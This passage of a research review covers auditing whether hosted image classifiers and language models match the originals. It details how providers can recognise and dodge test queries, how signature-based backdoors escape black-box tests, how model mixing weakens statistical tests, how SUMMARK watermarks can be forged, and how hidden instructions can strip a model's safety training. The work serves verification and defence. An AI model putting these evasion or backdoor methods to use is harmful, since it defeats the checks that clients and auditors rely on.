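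Another clue is how well an autoencoder can rebuild an image. Images with artificial changes to their pixels tend to come back noticeably different, and a threshold on this difference caught 91.2% of samples made that way. The same threshold caught only 2.3% of PublicCheck samples, as expected, since PublicCheck makes them with an autoencoder. When Wang and colleagues moved the threshold to catch 90% of PublicCheck samples, it also flagged about 50% of ordinary images. They also trained a neural network to tell PublicCheck samples from ordinary images, but it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

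They conclude that a dishonest provider would have to give up, because it can neither identify the tests nor afford to treat every query as one. But a 50% false-alarm rate would not stop every provider. A false alarm doesn't expose the provider, because the customer gets the original model's answer. A provider that had switched to a cheaper model would still keep about half its savings.

In return, the provider would escape most checks. If it filtered out 90% of samples regardless of how revealing they were, a sample with a 59% chance of exposing the altered model would have a 5.9% chance. Five independent samples would then expose the model about 26% of the time, compared with the 100% that Wang and colleagues measured without filtering.

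### Recognisers trained on the method

Hoque and colleagues built their own recognisers and tested them on five ways of making test samples, with three designs of image classifier and three datasets. The results for PublicCheck depended on what the recogniser had learned from:

| Samples used to train the recogniser | PublicCheck samples recognised | Ordinary queries flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
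| PublicCheck only | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| All five methods | 98.7% | 3.3% |
| The other four methods, without PublicCheck | 54.4% | 3.1% |

The recognisers had never seen the test samples, but samples made by the same method resemble one another, so keeping each sample secret until it is used is not enough. The other methods did no better when the provider knew which one the checker was using. The recognisers caught 99.8% of sensitive samples, all SDBF samples and 96.1% of MiSentry samples.

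A false-alarm rate of 1.0% barely limits the provider's use of the altered model. If it received a million queries, 100 of them PublicCheck tests, it would recognise about 98 of the tests and wrongly flag about 10,000 ordinary queries. It could answer every flagged query with the original model and still use the altered one for 99% of its customers' queries.

To recognize test queries, the provider also has to run every query through a model once. If this has to be the original model, a provider that switched to a cheaper one would save no computing time. Filtering out test queries would then be more useful for hiding a backdoor than for cutting costs.

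The 54.4% average combines very different results. Without any PublicCheck samples to learn from, the recogniser caught about 90% of them for traffic signs, 63% for small photographs in a hundred classes and 10% for ImageNet. Keeping the method secret could therefore help a developer who tests privately, but it is less likely to help in a public test, because the provider can buy samples as a client.

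### Why the two studies may differ

The simplest explanation is that the first recognisers were weak. Wang and colleagues mostly looked at one clue at a time, while Hoque and colleagues combined many. The neural network that scored 50% had apparently learned nothing, even though the threshold on rebuilt images already did better than chance, catching 90% of tests and leaving 50% of ordinary images alone, for an average of 70%.

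The images may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues used handwritten digits, small photographs and faces, while the later study included traffic signs and ImageNet, whose large and varied pictures are harder for an autoencoder to rebuild cleanly. The images can't be the whole explanation, because both studies used CIFAR-100, and the later recognisers detected at least 98% of the CIFAR-100 samples with all three classifiers.

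The samples may have differed too. Hoque and colleagues adapted PublicCheck's released code instead of using Wang and colleagues' samples, and the adapted version's samples exposed alterations only half as often. Any difference in how the two teams filtered out unnatural-looking candidates could make the samples easier to recognise. Running the later recognisers on the original samples would help settle this question.

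Until someone does, the later result should carry more weight, because one successful recogniser shows that a provider can identify a set of samples, but several unsuccessful ones don't show that a better one would fail. Hoque and colleagues also ignored when each query arrived and which account sent it, although a real provider could use both.

They report results only for image classifiers. They say their conclusions apply to the methods, models, datasets and alterations they tested, and to close variants, and that other black-box checks may still be secure.

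### Why a revealing sample can't be completely ordinary

When someone alters a model, its answers to good test samples change more often than its answers to ordinary inputs. Hoque and colleagues prove that this difference alone makes the test samples partly recognisable.

Let $P_F$ be the distribution of test samples, $P_G$ the distribution of ordinary inputs and $T$ a distribution of altered models. Write $s_T(x)$ for the probability that the label of input $x$ changes under an alteration drawn from $T$. Let $q_F$ be the average of this probability over test samples and $q_G$ its average over ordinary inputs. The gap between the two flip rates is

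$$\Delta_T = q_F - q_G.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set $A$ of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_F,P_G)=\sup_A |P_F(A)-P_G(A)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A recogniser's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of tests it catches and the share of ordinary inputs it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%. The theorem states that

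$$\mathrm{TV}(P_F,P_G) \ge |\Delta_T| \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{BA}_{\text{best}} \ge \frac{1+|\Delta_T|}{2}.$$

To prove the first part, note that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over all thresholds $t$, of the probability that the quantity is at least $t$. Therefore

$$\Delta_T = \int_0^1 \Big[P_F\big(s_T(x)\ge t\big) - P_G\big(s_T(x)\ge t\big)\Big]\,dt.$$

For each $t$, the bracket is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to one set of inputs, so its size is at most the total variation distance. The size of the integral is therefore also at most that distance.

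For the second part, suppose a recogniser flags the inputs in a set $A$. It catches a share $P_F(A)$ of the tests and leaves alone a share $1-P_G(A)$ of the ordinary inputs, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1+P_F(A)-P_G(A)}{2}.$$

The best choice of $A$ raises this to $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, and the first part of the theorem gives the bound.

PublicCheck samples flipped 29.35% of the time and ordinary images 7.095%, a gap of about 0.223. Some recogniser must therefore be able to tell the two apart with a balanced accuracy of at least $(1+0.223)/2$, or about 61.1%.

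The theorem also casts doubt on the result from the network that did no better than chance. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one PublicCheck sample exposed an alteration 59% of the time, while a randomly chosen image did so 10% to 20% of the time. If those averages describe similar alterations, the gap is at least 0.39, so a recogniser with a balanced accuracy of about 70% must exist.

Still, the guaranteed 61.1% is far below the 98.6% balanced accuracy that Hoque and colleagues achieved against PublicCheck. The difference is even clearer for sensitive samples, whose gap of 0.059 guarantees only 52.9%, yet the recognisers identified almost all of them. Hoque and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from traces left by how the samples are made. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method that leaves fewer traces and still reveals alterations more often than ordinary inputs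 do.

The flip-rate gap alone would also be of limited use to a cheating provider. Suppose it ran every query through both the original and the altered model, and returned the original's answer whenever they disagreed. It would pass every test, but customers would always get the same answers the original would have given. To benefit from an alteration that changes answers, the provider has to recognise tests by some clue other than the disagreement.

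### How many queries filtering adds

Suppose a checker wants ten mismatches before accusing the provider. If each query has a probability $p$ of producing one, the checker needs the smallest $n$ for which a binomial variable with $n$ trials and success rate $p$ is at least 10 with 95% probability. Hoque and colleagues measured $p$ before and after filtering:

| Test inputs | Flip rate before filtering | Flip rate after filtering | Queries for ten mismatches |
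|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 7.095% | 7.011% | 221 |
| PublicCheck, recogniser trained on PublicCheck | 29.35% | 0.384% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry, recogniser trained on MiSentry | 20.80% | 0.606% | 2,589 |
| PublicCheck, recogniser trained only on MiSentry | 29.35% | 22.79% | 66 |

Against a provider that knows the method, a client would need about 18 times as many PublicCheck samples as ordinary images. If the provider filtered out the recognized 98.1% of samples regardless of how likely they were to expose an alteration, the remaining flip rate would be about 0.55%. The measured rate was 0.384%, so the samples that escaped recognition were also less likely than the others to expose an alteration.

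The last row is PublicCheck's best case. The MiSentry recogniser caught only a quarter of PublicCheck samples, so those samples kept most of their advantage over ordinary images. Hoque and colleagues warn that this was the least effective transfer they tested and that better recognisers might reduce the advantage.

A typical client will send far fewer than 4,082 queries. At the filtered rate, a client that sends five PublicCheck samples has about a 1.9% chance of seeing a mismatch, and one that sends 13 has about a 4.9% chance. Suppose a client initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the provider has altered the model. If each sample has a 30% chance of exposing the alteration, 13 matching answers lower that estimate to about 0.1%. If the provider filters the samples as effectively as in the experiment, 13 matching answers lower it only to about 9.6%.

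Ordinary inputs avoid the problem because a provider can't tell which ones are tests. A client could do its normal work and later ask an independent server, which holds the original model, to answer a random selection of the same queries. The server would only need to run the original model, not search for special images. Neither the provider nor the client would know in advance which queries would be selected.

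Ordinary inputs reveal some alterations much more often than others. The following table shows how many queries, without filtering, give a 99% chance of at least one mismatch, calculated from the average flip rate that Hoque and colleagues measured for each type of alteration.

| Alteration | Flip rate, ordinary images | Images needed | Flip rate, PublicCheck | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
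| Storing the weights less precisely | 21.09% | 20 | 51.72% | 7 |
| Pruning | 11.61% | 38 | 40.84% | 9 |
| Backdoor with a visible trigger | 6.44% | 70 | 49.76% | 7 |
| Changing a few bits of the stored weights | 2.33% | 196 | 25.74% | 16 |
| Making the model misread one chosen image | 0.86% | 534 | 5.61% | 80 |
| Light fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.24% | 1,917 | 2.46% | 185 |

A client who mainly worries about a provider saving money can learn a good deal from a few dozen ordinary queries, but the same number would probably miss a small, targeted change. The table's figures are averages within each type, and the first row covers 8-bit to 4-bit weights, so a provider that compresses the model only slightly will be harder to catch than that row suggests.

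### What happens when samples become harder to recognise

Hoque and colleagues tried two ways of making test samples harder to recognise. The first was to narrow the range of uncertainty that MiSentry permits the original model to have about a sample. In an experiment with one classifier on ImageNet, narrowing this range from the full range found among ordinary images to the middle fifth reduced recognition from 95.0% to 72.4%. The flip rate also fell, from 26.8% to 17.6%.

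On balance, this helped the checker. If recognition and flipping were independent, the share of samples that escaped the filter and exposed the alteration would rise from about 1.3% to 4.9%. That is still below the 7% average for ordinary images, so the checker would probably do better using ordinary images instead of special samples.

A new method, MAZE, looks for images on which the original model and a collection of altered models disagree. The original model must process each image in much the same way as it processes ordinary ones. The margin, which is the gap between the scores of the image's two leading labels, must also be larger than it is for the tenth of ordinary images with the smallest margins.

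This last rule explains most of the loss. MAZE discards inputs with a small margin, which lie close to the decision boundary and are the most likely to expose the provider. A tenth of ordinary images fall below the cutoff, so ordinary traffic still includes some of these inputs. The MAZE samples flipped 7.19% of the time, compared with 7.095% for ordinary images. A checker would need 216 MAZE samples to get ten mismatches, five fewer than with ordinary images.

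MAZE samples weren't very well hidden either. A recogniser built with knowledge of the method caught 60.5% of them. In 26.2% of cases, though, MAZE couldn't find a suitable change and used the ordinary image instead. Excluding those cases, the recogniser caught 76.4%, and it wrongly flagged 5.2% of ordinary images.

Hoque and colleagues see MAZE as consistent with their theorem, since samples that nobody can distinguish from ordinary inputs can't flip much more often than those inputs do. It is consistent, but for a gap as small as MAZE's, the theorem guarantees only that a recogniser can reach a balanced accuracy barely above 50%, and the actual recogniser did much better. MAZE's samples lost their advantage without becoming hard to recognise, so their failure is stronger evidence about this design than about the best trade-off anyone could achieve.

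### Alterations that no efficient test can find

Even if the provider recognises none of the tests, matching answers prove only that the deployed model agrees with the original on the inputs the client tried. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how to alter any classifier so that no efficient test finds an input on which it differs from the original.

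In one example, a bank asks an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a backdoor that approves any application with certain tiny changes, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. It could then charge applicants to learn which changes to make. The bank could test the model on as many real applications as it liked and find nothing wrong.

The construction uses a digital signature. The altered model $f'$ contains the whole original $f$, together with a routine that treats one part of the input, $z$, as a possible signature on the rest, $m$:

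$$f'(m,z)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's chosen answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature on } m,\\ f(m,z) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The two models can differ only on inputs with a valid signature. Finding such an input without the attacker's signing key would require forging a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The flip rate on any test sample a client can make is therefore practically zero. If it were $2^{-128}$, for instance, a billion queries would have about one chance in $3\times10^{29}$ of finding a mismatch.

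The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but the digital signatures a developer would use to protect a verification key depend on the same assumption. An "efficient" tester is one whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The proof doesn't rule out an exhaustive search, which would take far too long to be useful.

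Test queries can still reveal a compressed or substituted model, because it answers many ordinary inputs differently from the original. The construction doesn't save the provider any money, since the provider has to run the original model and the signature check on every query. It is a danger to clients who fear sabotage, especially if they pass on inputs written by other people, as the bank does.

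Someone who can read the model may also notice the added routine. Goldwasser and colleagues call black-box undetectability a relatively weak guarantee. Reading the model wouldn't help an auditor find an input that triggers the backdoor, but an auditor with the original wouldn't need one, because comparing the served files with the developer's signed hashes would expose the alteration. Attested hardware can make this comparison for the client.

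Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read the whole model, but only for particular kinds of simple network trained on random features. A model with such a backdoor looks like an honestly trained one. These backdoors threaten a developer who pays someone else to train the model and has no clean copy. A developer who trained the original can still compare it with the served copy.

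Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this kind of secrecy is impossible against a well-equipped investigator if the attacker installs the backdoor by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. If those examples taught the model to recognise the trigger, an investigator with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. The proof assumes that the investigator can read the model's parameters and has examples with and without the trigger. An API client usually has neither, and the proof does not cover a provider that edits the parameters directly.

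Using queries alone, a client can add random noise to several copies of an input and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this defence, which can disrupt a backdoor that relies on tiny changes to the input. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's changes, and more noise makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the client adds can use larger changes, or design the backdoor to tolerate the noise.

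## Where clients of language-model services can get a genuine reference

A client needs genuine answers from the original model to look for mismatches. Whether it can get them without relying on the provider depends on who holds the model's parameters.

Some developers publish their models' parameters, as Meta does for Llama. A client or an auditor can then download the original model, run it and make a verification key without the provider's help. The largest models need more computing power than most clients have, but an auditor could rent it once and record the model's answers for many clients.

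If the parameters are secret and another company hosts or resells the model, the developer has to supply the reference. The developer can hand out a key, or clients can compare the host's answers with those from the developer's own API.

If one company both develops and serves the model, no outside reference exists. A client can save this month's answers and compare them with next month's, but this comparison, like a published hash, can reveal only later changes.

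### Why the same model gives different answers

Even a client who has the original model can't simply check that its answers match the service's. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At the lowest temperature, the program always takes the most likely token, so the answers should be repeatable.

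Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to several commercial services and to their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly. Rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and every later token depends on the ones before it. If two machines running the same model differed on 1% of tokens, only 61% of 50-token answers would match throughout, and only 8% of 250-token answers.

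Auditors therefore use statistical tests to judge whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. A test has a false-alarm rate, usually set at 5% or 1%, and a power, the probability that it detects a real difference.

### Comparing two collections of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the test that later studies use as their starting point. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to both the original model and the service. For any two answers to one prompt, $y$ and $y'$, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token:

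$$k(y,y')=\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i=y'_i].$$

If the same model produced both collections, two answers from different collections should agree about as often as two from the same collection. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures any shortfall. With $P$ for the original's answers and $Q$ for the service's,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

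Suppose the original completes "The sky is" with "blue" 70% of the time and "grey" 30%, while the altered model uses each word half the time. Two answers from the original agree 58% of the time, two from the altered model agree 50% of the time, and an answer from the original agrees with one from the altered model 50% of the time. The MMD is $0.58+0.50-2\times0.50=0.08$.

Small collections can differ by chance, so the auditor also pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the test reports a difference.

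Counting agreement position by position can miss differences between models. If one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" equally often, and another answers "red bus" or "blue car" equally often, both use each word equally often in each position, so the MMD between them is zero. Irena Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because tests that can detect every difference need many more samples.

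In simulations, five models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, with an average of ten answers per passage. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect altered versions of the models, which had less precise weights or a watermark in their text. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, a change that many clients would accept. It always detected a completely different model, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75% for the closest pairs.

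The team then tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. They compared each service with both the full-precision and the 16-bit model, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four run by Perplexity and three run by Amazon. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. However, its sample answers resembled one another more than those from Meta's version did. Either a different sampling setting or a different model could cause this, and the test can't distinguish between them.

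Passing doesn't prove that the weights are intact either. Together AI was one of only two companies that disclosed changes affecting their answers. It disclosed quantization, yet all its services passed. The test may have missed the quantization, or those services may not have been quantized. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, but according to the paper, the team didn't share the work with any of the providers before publication.

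### Asking each question only once

A client that sends the same prompt ten times may attract the provider's attention. The test in Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sends each prompt to the service only once and uses prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The auditor makes up for the missing repetitions by collecting many answers from its own copy of the original:

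1. It takes 100 prompts and gets one answer to each from the service.
2. It gets 100 answers to each prompt from the original.
3. It scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are to the original. The original's most likely token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
4. It works out where the service's score falls among the original's 100 scores.

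For prompt $i$, let $b_i$ be the number of the original's $m$ answers that score lower than the service's answer, and $t_i$ the number that tie with it. The position of the service's answer is

$$r_i=\frac{b_i+U_i\,t_i}{m},$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer that scores higher than 93 of the original's 100 answers, with no ties, has position 0.93.

If the service runs the original, its answers are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If an altered model often chooses words that the original considers unlikely, too many positions will be close to 1. The auditor sorts the $n$ positions from lowest to highest and compares the $i$-th, $r_{(i)}$, with $e_i=(i-\tfrac12)/n$, where it would fall if the positions were perfectly even. The measure of unevenness is

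$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_{(i)}-e_i\big)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

With four prompts, perfectly even positions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Positions of 0.15, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give $\omega^2\approx0.02$, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test, giving each test 100 queries. They varied the share of queries that the provider sent to the altered model, from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. A useless test would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

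| Altered model | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test. But neither test worked for the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, so a provider could use them to save a good deal of memory with little risk of failing either test.

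When Zhu and colleagues tested live services, the rank test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at one host, Nebius, and 99% at another, Novita. At a third, Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged Mistral-7B in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in only 19%. Hugging Face's software was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the team put the space back, the MMD test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

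The rank test needs the original model's probabilities, so it works only for models whose parameters the auditor has. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a provider that knows the method. Such a provider could use the original model to answer the prompts most likely to produce unusual scores.

### What the text doesn't reveal

Cai and colleagues tried several other ways to identify a model from its text, and a provider could get around all of them. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, but the classifiers were right only about half the time when distinguishing the original from its 8-bit version. In earlier work by other researchers, similar classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time.

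Asking models to identify themselves revealed little more than the names of their model family and developer. Their answers about their size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to claim another identity, and such instructions usually worked.

Standard exams often failed to reveal quantization too. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. The smaller Llama-3-8B lost about four percentage points on school mathematics when quantized, but a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting could blame such a gap on that setting.

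The MMD test also did worse than in the original study. Its power against 8-bit versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The 77.4% median from Irena Gao and colleagues also covers 4-bit weights and watermarks, which probably explains part of the difference. The test initially did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5% when the provider used the 8-bit version for only 20% of queries.

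The formula for the MMD explains why mixing is so effective. Suppose the provider sends a share $q$ of queries to the altered model and the rest to the original. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,(1-q)P+qQ\big)=q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q).$$

With $q=0.2$, the MMD falls to a twenty-fifth of its former value, from 0.08 to 0.0032 in the sky example. The auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to get the same power, or 6,250 queries instead of 250. However, mixing also makes the provider give up 80% of its savings from cheating.

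Log probabilities reveal more than text. An answer shows which token the model chose, while a log probability also shows how much probability the model assigned to it. If the original gives "blue" a probability of 0.70 and the service reports 0.62, a single query reveals the difference even though both models answered "blue". Cai and colleagues conclude that log probabilities can reveal even quantization, and call them the strongest software method.

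Log probabilities still aren't reliable enough to settle a dispute. The same model gave slightly different values on different processors and with different versions of the software, so an auditor has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. The auditor also needs the original model's parameters. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Mistral and Nebius didn't return log probabilities, and a provider that does return them can stop. Cai and colleagues favoured attested hardware because of these weaknesses.

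An auditor can also look for prompts that are especially sensitive to changes in the model. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extend fingerprint samples to language models in this way. *RESF* measures how fast the entropy of the model's output changes with its parameters, then uses the prompts with the fastest change in a statistical test. Like the similar calculation for sensitive image samples, this requires the original model's parameters. A developer could make such prompts for a secret model and give them to clients, but the provider might learn to recognise them, as Hoque and colleagues did with image samples.

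### Resellers of secret models

Clients sometimes buy access to a model from resellers because the developer's own API is too expensive or isn't sold in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services "shadow APIs". They found 17 in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services have since closed.

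Here the developer's API provides an outside reference. Yage Zhang and colleagues bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers and from the developers. They then used LLMmap, a program that sends a set of prompts and finds which known model's answers are closest. Of the 24 services, 11 were closest to a model other than the one they claimed to offer. The paper refers to the resellers by letter:

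| Model the client asked for | Closest match | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |

In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. At that rate, fewer than one of 24 honest services would fail on average, so chance is a poor explanation for 11 failures. But the trial covered only three of the eight models, and LLMmap can identify only models on its list, so the closest match may not be the model that answered.

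The first three rows of the table, which cover four services, look most like cheating, because a small free model appears in place of a more expensive one. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are the thinking and non-thinking modes of the same system, so a reseller could mix them up through a wrong setting. In four other cases, the client seems to have received a larger or newer model than it paid for. A reseller trying to save money is unlikely to do that, so these cases suggest careless routing or an LLMmap error.

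The model with the largest drop in quality passed the identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through all three resellers, although LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. The rate at which the resellers' answers agreed with Google's was also almost the same for all three, between 49.57% and 49.65%. The resellers might share a supplier or a fault, but Zhang and colleagues say that the scores alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

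A substitute model can also score about as well as the genuine one on a benchmark. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

### Telling a fault from a fraud

Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" only for a service sold under one model's name whose answers match another model's, and they don't claim to know what the seller intended. This caution is justified because honest mistakes can have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models. Its server ignored the model name in a request if only one model was running, so a client that asked for a different model would get the wrong one.

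To judge whether the change was deliberate, a client can check whether it saves the provider money and whether it continues after a complaint. It would be stronger evidence if the service answered well-known test questions with the original model and reworded versions with another. A faulty setting would normally affect both, so a provider that treats them differently has probably built a filter to recognise tests.

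Developers can help clients find faults by publishing tests along with their own service's results. Moonshot AI has released such a test suite for its Kimi K2 model. These tests give clients a reference that didn't come from the host, and they help an honest host find its own mistakes. They are much weaker against a dishonest host, which can download the same questions and send them to the original model.

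### When the developer is also the provider

If a company serves its own secret model, an outside auditor could create a reference if the company cooperated. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this called SUMMARK, which uses the short summary of the model's reasoning that many services show alongside an answer.

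The auditor first gets access to each model the company plans to offer. It uses a secret key to assign each model its own set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary, with limited overlap between sets. It then trains an adapter, a small add-on that makes the model use its assigned tokens more often in summaries. The final answers carry no watermark.

To check a summary $s$ of length $T$ from a service that claims to run model $m$, the auditor counts how many of its tokens belong to that model's set. It compares this count, $C_m(s)$, with the average $\mu_m(T)$ and spread $\sigma_m(T)$ that it measured beforehand:

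$$Z_m(s)=\frac{C_m(s)-\mu_m(T)}{\sigma_m(T)}.$$

Suppose genuine summaries of a certain length contain 50 of these tokens on average, with a spread of 5. A summary with 32 would score $-3.6$, which suggests that another model wrote it. A client can't count these tokens without the key, so SUMMARK is private verification by a third party.

Ziyi Zhang and colleagues tested SUMMARK on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, in seven combinations of claimed and substituted model, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. On average, SUMMARK detected 99.9% of substitutions for mathematics, 97.5% for general questions and 100% for programming. The lowest detection rate for any combination was 87.4%. The best classifier without a watermark averaged 86.8% for mathematics and less for the other two.

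SUMMARK could often detect quantization too. It flagged 92% to 99.9% of summaries from 8-bit versions of the three larger models, but between 4% and 45% for the smallest model, depending on the subject.

Forging the watermark was hard but possible. In one attack, the provider studied genuine summaries, estimated which tokens the watermark favoured and made a substitute model use them more often. The auditor accepted 4.2% of these forgeries on average and 21.6% in the worst case. In a stronger attack, the provider trained the substitute to imitate genuine summaries, and the auditor accepted 62.9% of the forgeries in the worst case. A company that serves the genuine model to some customers would have plenty of summaries to train on.

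The auditor also has to let the provider use the adapters without letting it copy them. Ziyi Zhang and colleagues suggest that the auditor could host them or put them inside protected software, but they don't build this part. Since SUMMARK identifies a model by its family and size, a backdoored copy of the same size might work with the genuine adapter and pass. Their experiments don't include such a copy.

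The larger problem is that a genuine summary doesn't show which model wrote the answer. A provider could have a cheap model do the reasoning and write the answer, then have the genuine model summarise the reasoning. The summary would carry the right watermark, and the provider would keep most of its savings because a summary is usually much shorter than the reasoning. Ziyi Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that certifying the answer would require a separate link between the answer and the summary, or attestation of the service.
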